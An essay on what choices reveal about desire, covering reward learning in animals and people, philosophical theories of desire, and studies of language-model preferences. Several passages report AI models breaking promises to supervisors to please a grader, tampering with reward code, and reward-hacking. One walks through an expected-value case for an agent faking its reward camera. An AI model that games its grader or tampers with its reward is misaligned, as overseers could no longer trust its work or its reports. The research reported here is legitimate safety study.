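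Suppose the juice has a reward of 1, nothing of value follows it, and the monkey's estimate for the light starts at 0. The first juice produces an error of 1. If the monkey moves its estimate halfway each time, the estimate goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. As it approaches 1, the juice stops producing an error because the monkey expects it. The light still produces one, because nothing tells the monkey when it will blink. (Pober notes that some neuroscientists doubt that these brain circuits compute reward.)

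If the experimenter disconnects the juice, the monkey will still press the left lever at the next blink. Its choice reflects its estimate of the reward, which is close to 1, not the reward it is about to get, which is 0. Choices are direct evidence of what an agent has learned to expect. They are evidence of the reward signal only because the signal produced those expectations, and only where the agent has had enough experience for them to be accurate.

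### Refusing a drug you have never taken

Suppose a guest at the party offers Ruth a highly addictive drug. She has never taken it, but she has read a lot about it. She correctly predicts that a dose would set off an intense reward signal in her brain and that she would then want more. She turns it down without effort.

Let the signal from one dose be 10. Ruth's learned estimate for taking the drug is −4, because she associates it with ruined careers and a cousin in hospital, and her estimate for declining is 0. With σ at 1, she would have about a 2% chance of accepting. If she did accept, the prediction error would be 10 − (−4) = 14. Moving her estimate halfway to 10 would raise it to 3, and her chance of accepting at the next party would be 95%.

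Ruth's refusal shows that her estimate is low, but not that the drug would be unrewarding, since a dose would have produced a signal of 10 at any point. Watching her refuse a hundred times wouldn't help the observer, because in this simple model her estimate changes only when she takes the drug. Reading about the drug changes only her beliefs. According to Pober, the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder draw a similar line between intellectual expectations, which are beliefs, and gut-level ones, which the brain's reward system computes. Ruth has an inaccurate gut-level expectation about the drug despite her accurate belief.

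She can refuse the drug even though she knows she would rate it at 3 after a single dose, because she judges that future by her current desires. A life spent looking for the next dose, with no time for her sister or her exams, is bad by those desires.

But the refusal doesn't prove that she is indifferent to the signal either. A Ruth who cared only about the total discounted signal over her life could refuse too. If addiction lowered the signal by 2 at every later step and γ were 0.9, taking the drug would be worth 10 − 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = −8 to her. To tell the two apart, we could offer a dose that causes no craving or harm but makes her miss her friends' toast. The Ruth who cares only about the signal would accept unless the toast would produce a larger signal. The other Ruth might accept too, since most people like feeling good, but she would weigh the dose against how much she cares about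 her friends.

### Turner's pizza and Byrnes's demon

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) applies similar reasoning to machines. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce reward optimisers.

Suppose you go out for pizza with friends. The first bite sets off a reward signal, which strengthens the thoughts that led you to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see everyone". The signal would strengthen the thought "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if you had been thinking it. Similarly, if a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen whatever makes the robot recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later find out how the button works,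 but pressing it would only make the robot more inclined to press it again, which doesn't help a robot that aims at tidy rooms. Such a robot even has a reason to avoid the button, since a robot devoted to pressing it would leave the rubbish on the floor.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean they want it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. An agent that pursues reward, one that pursues the goal and one that pursues red things would all do equally well. Success in training therefore doesn't determine which aim the agent has acquired, any more than its choices do.

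Mathematical proofs also show that some learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward. These proofs assume that a large reward anywhere eventually affects every estimate the learner has. A learner like that would discover the drug on the other side of the world and travel there to take it. Turner points out that real learners can't explore so thoroughly, because a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Without trying the drug, a person doesn't get the signal that would make her want it.

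Turner's essay is about methods that make rewarded actions more likely without building a model of the world. Steve Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, considers learners that plan using such a model. He imagines an agent with no initial desires and a demon who can edit her desires. The demon receives the reward signal but understands nothing else. If the agent gives something 10 points of desire and it brings a reward of −5, the demon makes whatever the agent is thinking about less desirable to her. The agent and the demon together form a system that maximises reward, but the agent herself just plans to get what she desires.

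The agent may eventually learn about the reward signal and come to desire it too. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, in which an agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. He thinks nearly all people have the weak drive but not the strong one. One reason they lack the strong drive is that a learner who can already predict a reward has no prediction error left to learn from. As a child, Ruth learns that sweets are nice. Years later she learns that sweets cause signals in her brain, but by then the thought of sweets already predicts the reward, so the thought of brain signals gains no appeal.

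Suppose her estimate of the reward is the sum of the weights of the ideas she has in mind, and each error changes those weights equally. If the reward is 1 and "sweets" has reached a weight of 1 before she hears about brain signals, the error is 0 and "brain signals" stays at 0. If both ideas had been in her mind from the first sweet, each would have ended with a weight of 0.5. The order in which an agent learns things can therefore affect whether it comes to want its reward signal.

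### Agents that would pursue the signal

When an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage, researchers call it *wireheading*. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through a wire in their brains.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving ideal agents a "delusion box" that let them change what they observed. An agent that chooses actions to maximise the reward it will observe would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward. An agent that seeks knowledge wouldn't, because it can't learn about the world from observations it has made up.

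Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a similar conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). In their example, a box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent could conclude that its reward is the number on the box or that it is whatever number is in front of the camera. The two have always been the same, so the agent can't tell from past experience which explanation is right. It can test them by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

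The experiment may be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera theory is unlikely. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, γ is 0.99, and the agent gives the camera theory a probability of 10%. If that theory is right, the agent can use the paper to earn an extra 0.4 at every step from now on, worth 0.4/(1 − 0.99) = 40. If it is wrong, the agent loses at most 0.6 on one step. The expected gain is 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 3.46, so the agent should try it.

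This argument assumes that the agent thinks of the camera theory, gives it a reasonable probability, and is physically able to interfere. Above all, it assumes that the agent chooses plans by how much reward it predicts it will receive. Turner accepts that an agent designed this way would wirehead, as would AIXI, a theoretical ideal that maximises reward by definition. But he denies that training produces such agents in practice. His own case assumes that thoughts about reward are rare early in training, and that the agent doesn't stumble on the button before it can foresee what pressing it would do. A forum post, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern Branwen disagrees with Turner and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

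Neither side can settle the question by definition. Ruth's accurate beliefs about the drug would give her a reason to take it if she judged plans by the signal they would bring, but they give her a reason to avoid it if she judges plans by what she has learned to care about.

### Language models and their graders

Turner's assumption that thoughts of reward come late in training is doubtful for language models. They learn from text before reinforcement learning begins, and some of that text is about reinforcement learning. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case. He also mentioned that training on many kinds of task might favour reward-based thinking, because it would be useful in all of them.

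The simple rule for sharing credit shows why. Suppose a model trains on nine kinds of task, each with a reward of 1. Each task activates an idea of its own, such as "fix the bug", and all of them activate the idea "the grader will like this", where the *grader* is the automatic process that scores the model's answers. Every task adds to the shared idea's weight, so that weight ends up at 0.9, while each of the other ideas ends up at 0.1. If "the user will like this" is also active every time, the two shared ideas end up at about 0.47 each. Real networks are much more complicated, but an observer has the same problem, because both ideas favor the same answer unless the one the user would like differs from the one the grader would score highest.

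Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such conflicts. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, which included no safety training. They trained each version further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. Another set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished at any cost. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in their instructions because a model might recognise the test and behave as it thought the testers wanted.

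The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

If we convert these rates to differences in value as before, with σ at 1, the change in belief raised the value of breaking the promise by about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one, so the late version was far more sensitive to what it thought the grader rewarded.

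To test whether later versions just learn more from documents, Højmark and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. The models increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leaders and European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, training changed their behaviour much less. The method also mostly worked on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party, although the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The effect was strong in a different model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one style choice, that model shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

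Other evidence comes from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that steering the model against this representation lowered the reward it earned in training. So the representation seems to have helped produce the behaviour.

These results are evidence against the idea that models never take reward into account. But they don't show that the models are reward optimisers in Turner's sense, since nobody offered them a high score for leaving the task undone. They also don't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition of *reward-seeking* includes a model that pleases the grader only to avoid being modified, and while the grader is watching, such a model behaves just like one that wants approval for its own sake.

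A more direct test is whether a model will tamper with its reward signal. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of cheating, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It changed the code in fewer than one trial in 500. That was an older model, and opportunities to tamper may become more common. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that models that help to evaluate their own work could gain control over their reward signals.

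### Wanting without liking

Pursuing something and enjoying it can also occur separately in animals. Kent Berridge, who worked on the salt experiment, and Terry Robinson (not the Robinson of that experiment) call the two *wanting* and *liking*. In a 1998 study, they gave rats a toxin that destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the parts of the brain involved in reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved with food in front of them, so the researchers fed them by tube. They then put sweet and bitter liquids into the rats' mouths and filmed their faces. The rats made the usual tongue movements to sugar and gapes to bitterness. Berridge and Robinson concluded that the rats still liked sugar but no longer wanted it.

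An observer who saw only the rats' choices would have concluded that food gave them no pleasure. The toxin also makes it hard for rats to move, so their failure to eat doesn't prove that they had stopped wanting food. An experiment by Cindy Wyvell and Berridge (2000) is more convincing because the rats' effort increased. Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into a small area of the rats' brains. A cue that had come with sugar then made the rats press much harder for more sugar, but they didn't make more of the pleased tongue movements when they tasted it.

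In most of Ruth's choices, wanting and liking probably match closely enough that an observer can infer one from the other. If she orders the same pudding every week, she very likely enjoys it. The inference is least reliable for things that act directly on the wanting system. After a year on the drug, she might pay more for each dose while enjoying it less. The rising price would be evidence of her craving, but the observer would need evidence other than her choices to measure her pleasure.

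### Is a desire a state of the reward system?

Arpaly and Schroeder think that desire is the reward system, just as water turned out to be H₂O, a comparison Haas quotes. On their theory, to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, which means that perceiving it or thinking of it would help to produce a learning signal. In their example, Juan steps back at the right moment while dancing and his partner smiles. If the smile makes his brain release a positive learning signal, he wants her to smile, probably because he wants her approval. The theory allows for standing desires, because the brain can be organised to respond in this way even when it isn't responding. It also implies that the man who compulsively turns on radios has no desire to turn them on, if the sound of a radio produces no learning signal in his brain.

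Pober argues that Arpaly and Schroeder have picked the wrong part of the system. In his examples, Marge finds the thought of frogs' legs disgusting, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer's mouth waters at a chocolate bar he remembers from childhood, but he finds it much too sweet when he bites into it. Frogs' legs are a reward for Marge and the chocolate isn't one for Homer, so the original theory seems to imply that she wanted the frogs' legs all along and that he didn't want the chocolate. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that Marge wanted something more general, such as things that taste like chicken, and didn't know that frogs' legs qualified. Pober finds it more natural to say that she acquired a new desire and that Homer did want the chocolate.

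His own theory is that to want something is for the reward system to *expect* it to be rewarding. His main argument is that a desire for juice must be active before the juice arrives, because it has to make the monkey press the lever. The brain's response to the light comes early enough to do this, but its response to receiving the juice comes too late.

Arpaly and Schroeder object that an expectation can be true or false, whereas a desire can't. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, but differ in what a person should do with them. If it rains, she should give up the belief, but if she had a machine that controlled the weather, the desire would be a reason to use it. This reply seems right, but it shows only that a desire could involve a prediction, not that every prediction of reward is a desire.

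Haas proposes a broader theory, in which to want something is to unconsciously attribute either immediate reward or expected value to it. The theory covers desires for means as well as ends. Grinding coffee beans may give no reward, but someone who wants coffee attributes expected value to grinding them.

The theories disagree about Ruth and the drug.

| Theory | Does she want it before she has tried it? | Does she want it once she is addicted? |
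|---|---|---|
| Desire is a disposition to act | No | Yes |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | Yes, if a dose would act as a reward | Yes, but less than her behaviour suggests |
| Pober | No | Yes, about as much as her behaviour suggests |
| Haas | No | Yes |

The difference in the last column affects how much we should blame an addict. Pober reads Berridge and Robinson's work as showing that addictive drugs make the brain overestimate how rewarding the next dose will be, though Berridge and Robinson interpret the brain circuits involved differently. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that the extra motivation isn't part of the addict's desire, so it shouldn't count against her when we judge her by her desires. For Pober, the overestimate is part of the desire, so any excuse for her needs a different basis.

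Pober's theory puts desire much closer to what choices reveal, and it better explains what Ruth does tonight. Arpaly and Schroeder have still identified something real, since how her brain would respond to a dose helps predict what she would pursue afterwards. But it seems clearer to call that a hypothetical desire than to say she secretly wants the drug while turning it down.

### Reward as evidence

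*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) separates the signal that teaches an agent from what the agent ultimately aims at. It starts from the observation that people expect reward to be both. To teach the agent, reward has to be something simple and innate, like the taste of sugar. But if people ultimately aim at these innate signals, then science and love are only ways of getting more of them, and the best life is spent pressing a button that delivers them. If people instead aim at acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, we have to explain how they acquire those goals. Learning is the natural explanation, but learning already requires something to aim at.

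De Font-Reaulx suggests that the signal is evidence about a further quantity, *basic value*, which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. He compares this to sight. Light on the retina gives us evidence of how far away a tree is, but we see the tree, not the light. Likewise, a pleasant taste gives Ruth evidence that a fruit is worth eating, but the taste signal isn't her aim.

On this view, wireheading produces misleading evidence. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 5% chance that the drug has high basic value for her. If she didn't know how it worked, she might think a drug that was good for her was 20 times as likely to produce an intense signal as one that wasn't. An intense signal from one dose would then raise her probability to about 51%, because the odds would go from 1:19 to 20:19. But she knows that the drug produces the signal whether or not it is good for her, so the signal should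 leave her probability at 5%.

Addicts often know how their drug works and crave it anyway. De Font-Reaulx's comparison with optical illusions can partly explain why the craving persists, since two lines may still look unequal after we have measured them. But people who have measured the lines seldom act as if they were unequal, while addicts do act on their cravings. The theory therefore describes people whose reflection succeeds better than people whose reflection fails. De Font-Reaulx accepts that learning can fail. Simple temporal-difference learning reaches the right estimates if its signals are correct on average, but it never will if basic value depends on healthy eating and the signals respond to sugar.

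It is also unclear what makes an estimate of basic value correct. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind and says that nothing in the world has to match it. A man called Kurt could devote his life to holiness even if holiness did not exist. This definition is enough to explain Kurt's behaviour, but if nothing settles what is really worth pursuing, it is hard to say what the drug's signal misleads Ruth about.

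An observer can at least test whether an agent treats reward as evidence. The observer could offer Ruth a taste of an unfamiliar fruit, or a harmless pill that produces the same reward signal without any food. If she wants only the signal, she should pay the same for either. If she treats the signal as evidence about what is worth eating, she should pay for the fruit and not want the pill.

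## What do the choices of language models reveal?

Language models are convenient subjects for inferring preferences from choices. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, each time from a fresh start, and can swap the options or change a single word. Ruth, by contrast, can leave only one party on a Friday, and she remembers it at the next one. If the developer has released the model for others to run, the researcher can also read the exact probability of each answer. But most of these choices have no consequences, because the model doesn't receive what it picks.

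### Fitting a utility to each outcome

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure that most later studies use or criticise. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

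They then gave each outcome a utility that varies from one occasion to the next around an average, μ, with a variance of σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The formula does the same job as the softmax rule, but it lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. A program finds the averages and variances that best fit the answers. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, it asks about only some of them, mostly pairs whose utilities look close.

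Researchers test the fitted utilities by using them to predict choices that were held out of the fitting. Random guessing would be right half the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

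Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its possible results. In 20 short scenarios, the larger models' utilities for intermediate situations were close to what a value function would give if only the final situations had reward. This suggests that the fitted numbers are values rather than rewards. For example, a model may rank "You receive $500,000" highly because of what money can buy.

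The most disturbing results were the exchange rates. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in one country, the researchers fitted a curve

U(N) = a log N + b

to the utilities of different quantities, N. If a is 1 for two countries and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten lives in one have the same utility as one life in the other. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

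A good fit shows that a single ranking can summarise a model's answers and predict its answers to more questions of the same kind. Random answers would not pass this test, but passing it doesn't show whose ranking it is. Mazeika and colleagues also told a Llama model to play different American politicians, and fitted utilities to its answers in each role. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. One network can produce very different utility functions, depending on the role it is given. The answers it gives without such an instruction may belong to another role, the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to play. That assistant's ranking still matters, because it is the role users mostly deal with.

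### Order, wording and format

Language models sometimes choose an option by its label instead of its outcome. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick. They therefore average over the two orders, which turns a constant "A" into a 50% preference. This made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

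The example of the car is convincing, but averaging can distort the size of a preference. Suppose x is worth 1 more than y, the label "A" adds 3 to whichever option has it, and the model follows the softmax rule with σ at 1. It will choose x 98% of the time when x is A and 12% of the time when x is B. The average is 55%, which implies a difference of only 0.2. If x were worth 5 more, the average would imply a difference of about 2.8. Averaging gets the order right, but it distorts exchange rates, which depend on the relative sizes of differences, because it shrinks small differences more than large ones. A researcher could average the logarithms of the odds, which gives the correct difference in the first case, (4 − 2)/2 = 1, but only if she can measure probabilities near 0 and 1 accurately.

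Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, relabelled the options and placed them inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated across these changes. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found much less stable answers to survey questions about cultural values. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for an option's label instead of its text, changed the answers of every model tested, often by more than the real differences between human cultures.

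The two results are compatible. A list that includes both an asteroid strike and a free kayak will produce a high correlation even if the model often reverses its choice between a kayak and a horse. Survey questions cover finer differences of opinion, where a small effect of the format can decide the answer. So we can trust the broad ranking more than the order of two outcomes that are close together.

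### More of a good thing

If Ruth would rather go to a concert than stay in, she should also prefer the same concert from a better seat to staying in. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested language models in this way. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had a model write three better and three worse versions of each, making a seven-rung ladder. After checks by people and another model, they kept 100 ladders. They then had the tested models choose between every rung and 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. As the rungs improve, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose the ladder's statement.

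On average across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the curves passed, but the choices were still predictable. Given one trial in which a language model chose the rung and another in which it didn't, a simple statistical model gave the first a higher probability of that choice 91.8% of the time. When shown two rungs of one ladder side by side, the language models also recognised the better one 97.3% of the time. So a language model might choose the good seat over the bad seat, the bad seat over a night in, and a night in over the good seat.

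A single small dip in a curve is enough to fail the test, and most curves were close to a rising line, so many of the failures were probably minor. However, a model whose choices did not depend on the rungs would pass, since a flat line never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning switched on, but its average curves were also notably flat, so its score may partly reflect insensitivity to the differences between rungs.

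These results count against the claim that coherence grows with scale. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Models scored highest on outcomes about life and species and lowest on religion and personal freedom, subjects on which the people who wrote their training text disagree. Ajayi and colleagues suggest the models may be reproducing those disagreements faithfully.

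A related problem arises when a model judges what somebody else wants. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines programs that ask a language model to turn a person's description of her tastes into numbers. It finds that no single stable utility in dollars could reproduce the model's average judgements. If Ruth's assistant worked this way, its estimate of her preferences could contain contradictions that her actual preferences don't have.

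### From decisions to costs

A choice between two certain outcomes doesn't require the model to estimate probabilities. Most practical decisions do, and then the observer has to separate what the model believes from what it cares about. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried this with medical diagnosis. They gave a model a patient's details and asked how likely a condition was. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision. They then looked for the loss function that best explained its decisions, given its stated probabilities. This is inverse reinforcement learning for one-step decisions.

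Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness, and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is p, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 4p. The best policy is to rule it out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. An observer who sees where the decisions change can work out the ratios of the penalties but, as with Ruth's rewards, not their overall scale.

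As with Ruth's abscess, the estimate also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose a model that can't defer starts to diagnose an illness when its stated probability reaches 20%. It seems to treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if it was really acting on a probability of 40%, the ratio is only 1.5. Yamin and colleagues added random errors to the probabilities and found that the estimates barely changed. The estimates would still be wrong, though, if a model consistently understated its probabilities.

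They tested four models on decisions about heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each set of costs explains.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
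| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. For Llama the advantage is small, and it almost disappears if the model reports its costs for each case separately (60%). For the other three models the advantage is large, and anyone who relied on those models' descriptions of their priorities would often predict the wrong decision.

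The last column is harder to interpret. Reminding a model of a probability it had produced made it defer less, as if it now considered deferring worse. With the original prompt, some models deferred almost every time, which shows that they saw little downside to deferring, but very little about how they weighed a false alarm against a missed illness. A reminder shouldn't change these preferences if they depend only on the model, so they may depend on the prompt too.

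This affects predictions too. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the models' decisions would improve with accurate probabilities, assuming the costs stayed fixed. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, so larger predicted improvements tended to go with smaller actual ones. The correlation was 0.75 when they used the costs fitted after the change, but nobody would have those costs in advance. The effect of telling a model which costs to use was more predictable. Its decisions usually moved in the right direction, though they often moved too little or too far, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning moved the wrong way in a quarter of cases.

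Random lapses are another source of error, because an observer who ignores them will underestimate strong preferences, as in the example of the driver and the red light. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds to a softmax rule some chance that the language model picks an option at random. It compares preferences inferred from fifteen kinds of economic choice with preferences inferred from strategic games, which is a more demanding test than predicting more answers to the same kind of question.

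### Reading a reward from output probabilities

In one special case, an observer can calculate the reward signal that trained a language model from the model's probabilities. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from an earlier version, called the *reference model*. Let x be a prompt and y a complete answer. Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the reference model gives that answer, and π(y|x) the probability that the trained model does. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

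Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − λ Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose training has found the best possible policy. Then moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't increase the total. Adding probability to answer y increases it at a rate of

r(x,y) − λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − λ

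so this rate must be the same for every answer to the prompt. If we call the part that doesn't depend on the answer C(x), we get

r(x,y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + C(x)

Suppose a user asks whether his poem is good, λ is 0.5, and there are only two possible answers.

| Answer | Reference model | Trained model | λ log(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | 40% | 0.69 |
| Flattering | 90% | 60% | −0.20 |

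The honest answer therefore earned about 0.90 more reward than the flattering one. The trained model still flatters the user most of the time, so an observer who applied the ordinary softmax rule to its choices alone would conclude that training had rewarded flattery. Comparing it with the reference model shows that training pushed it toward honesty. Because C(x) is unknown, we can't compare rewards across prompts. If the trainer had added 5 to the reward for every answer to prompts about poems, the trained model's probabilities would be the same.

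The calculation requires λ, both models' probabilities for whole answers, and training that reached the best policy. Real training may stop early. If it had stopped when the honest answer reached 25%, the same formula would give a difference of 0.55 instead of 0.90. Developers may also train a model in several stages with different rewards, use methods without this penalty, or keep the reference model private. Since a network uses the same internal numbers for all its answers, training on poems can also change its answers about recipes, even if no recipe earned a reward.

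The formula produces a reward function whether or not its assumptions hold. If someone damaged a model at random, we could compare it with the original and calculate a reward function for which the damaged model was the best possible policy. So the existence of such a function is not evidence that anyone trained the model on it. Even when every assumption holds, the formula gives the reward signal used in training, and the model may have come to want something else.

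A good way to test a method for inferring utility functions from choices is to give a model a known utility function and see whether the method recovers it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) ran this test on choices that a model makes with a single token, the unit of text it produces at each step. A model gives every possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, so the rule describes how the model makes one-token choices, whereas for people it is only an assumption. The researchers trained an open model to have a utility function at two levels of risk aversion, meaning how much it favoured a safe sum over a gamble with the same average payout. Their method recovered both levels precisely from choices the model had not seen in training.

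This shows that the method works on a model that has a utility function of the assumed form, but not that an unmodified model has one, because the score for "A" may reflect a preference for the letter as well as for the outcome. The test also used an installed utility rather than the reward signal from a developer's ordinary training. And it measured the model's preferences before it reasons, which could differ from those it acts on afterwards.

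### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

A person who wants something will usually make an effort to get it. Zhou and Ackerman used their fitted utilities to test whether language models do the same. They asked models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other models judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome was attached to each. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt.

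| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first produced better work |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high | An outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| A plea to try hard | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Offering the models outcomes they preferred didn't detectably improve their work, but a plea to try hard improved it a lot. So the models could do better, and the judges could tell when they did. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than offering no prize.

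Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these fitted preferences are not desires that motivate models as similar preferences would motivate an animal. Their result is strong evidence against assuming that the preferences are such desires. But if desire is a disposition to do what one believes will bring something about, what the models believed also matters. A person who doubted that an essay competition could save 1,000 lives might not try any harder either. The models' response to harmful outcomes suggests that they did take account of the prize, though training to avoid helping with harm could explain that response without any belief about the sponsor. The researchers also left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

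The preferences fitted to a model's choices may guide its advice more than its effort. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Utility Engineering* similarly found that the largest models chose their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time when they answered freely, such as when asked which painting to save from a fire. Naming a painting is still a statement of preference, so this result shows less about how models act than it may seem to.

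Other studies compare a model's general principles with its choices in particular situations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) asks a model about a preference in the abstract, such as its attitude to risk, and then varies the wording or details of a concrete case. In a review, Nottingham objects to some of these cases, including one in which the model has to answer as Peter, an attractive man with a salary of $80,000. A choice made as Peter may reveal only what the model expects of someone like him. Nottingham prefers a study that found a gap between models' stated and revealed rankings of sixteen values, though it tested only two models. A commenter on the review doubts that such values are the right place to look for a language model's strong preferences, and guesses that these would concern things like repetitive work and meaningless text.

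### Trading points against pain

Animals will put up with more cold for better food, and researchers treat such trade-offs as some evidence that they feel pleasure and pain. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, with the stated goal of getting as many as possible. The researchers told the model that choosing 3 would also bring momentary pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10 or a description from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another version, they told it that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They ran each prompt 50 times on nine models. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine chose 3 every time.

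Four of the nine models made at least one clear trade-off, in which they mostly took the points up to some intensity of pain and mostly gave them up beyond it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra step on the ten-point pain scale cut the odds of choosing 3 by 94%. If a model switches from 3 to 2 at an intensity of 5, it seems to value avoiding that pain at one point, just as Ruth's payments put a price on her toothache. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity, which shows only that they valued avoiding it at more than one point.

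Ruth's toothache arrives whether or not she predicted it correctly, and she can then pay to end it. In this game, though, the model reads a sentence about pain and produces a digit, and no pain follows. The experiment therefore measures how the description affects the choice. A model that wanted to avoid pain would respond to the description, but so would a model that had learned from human writing how people respond to threats of pain.

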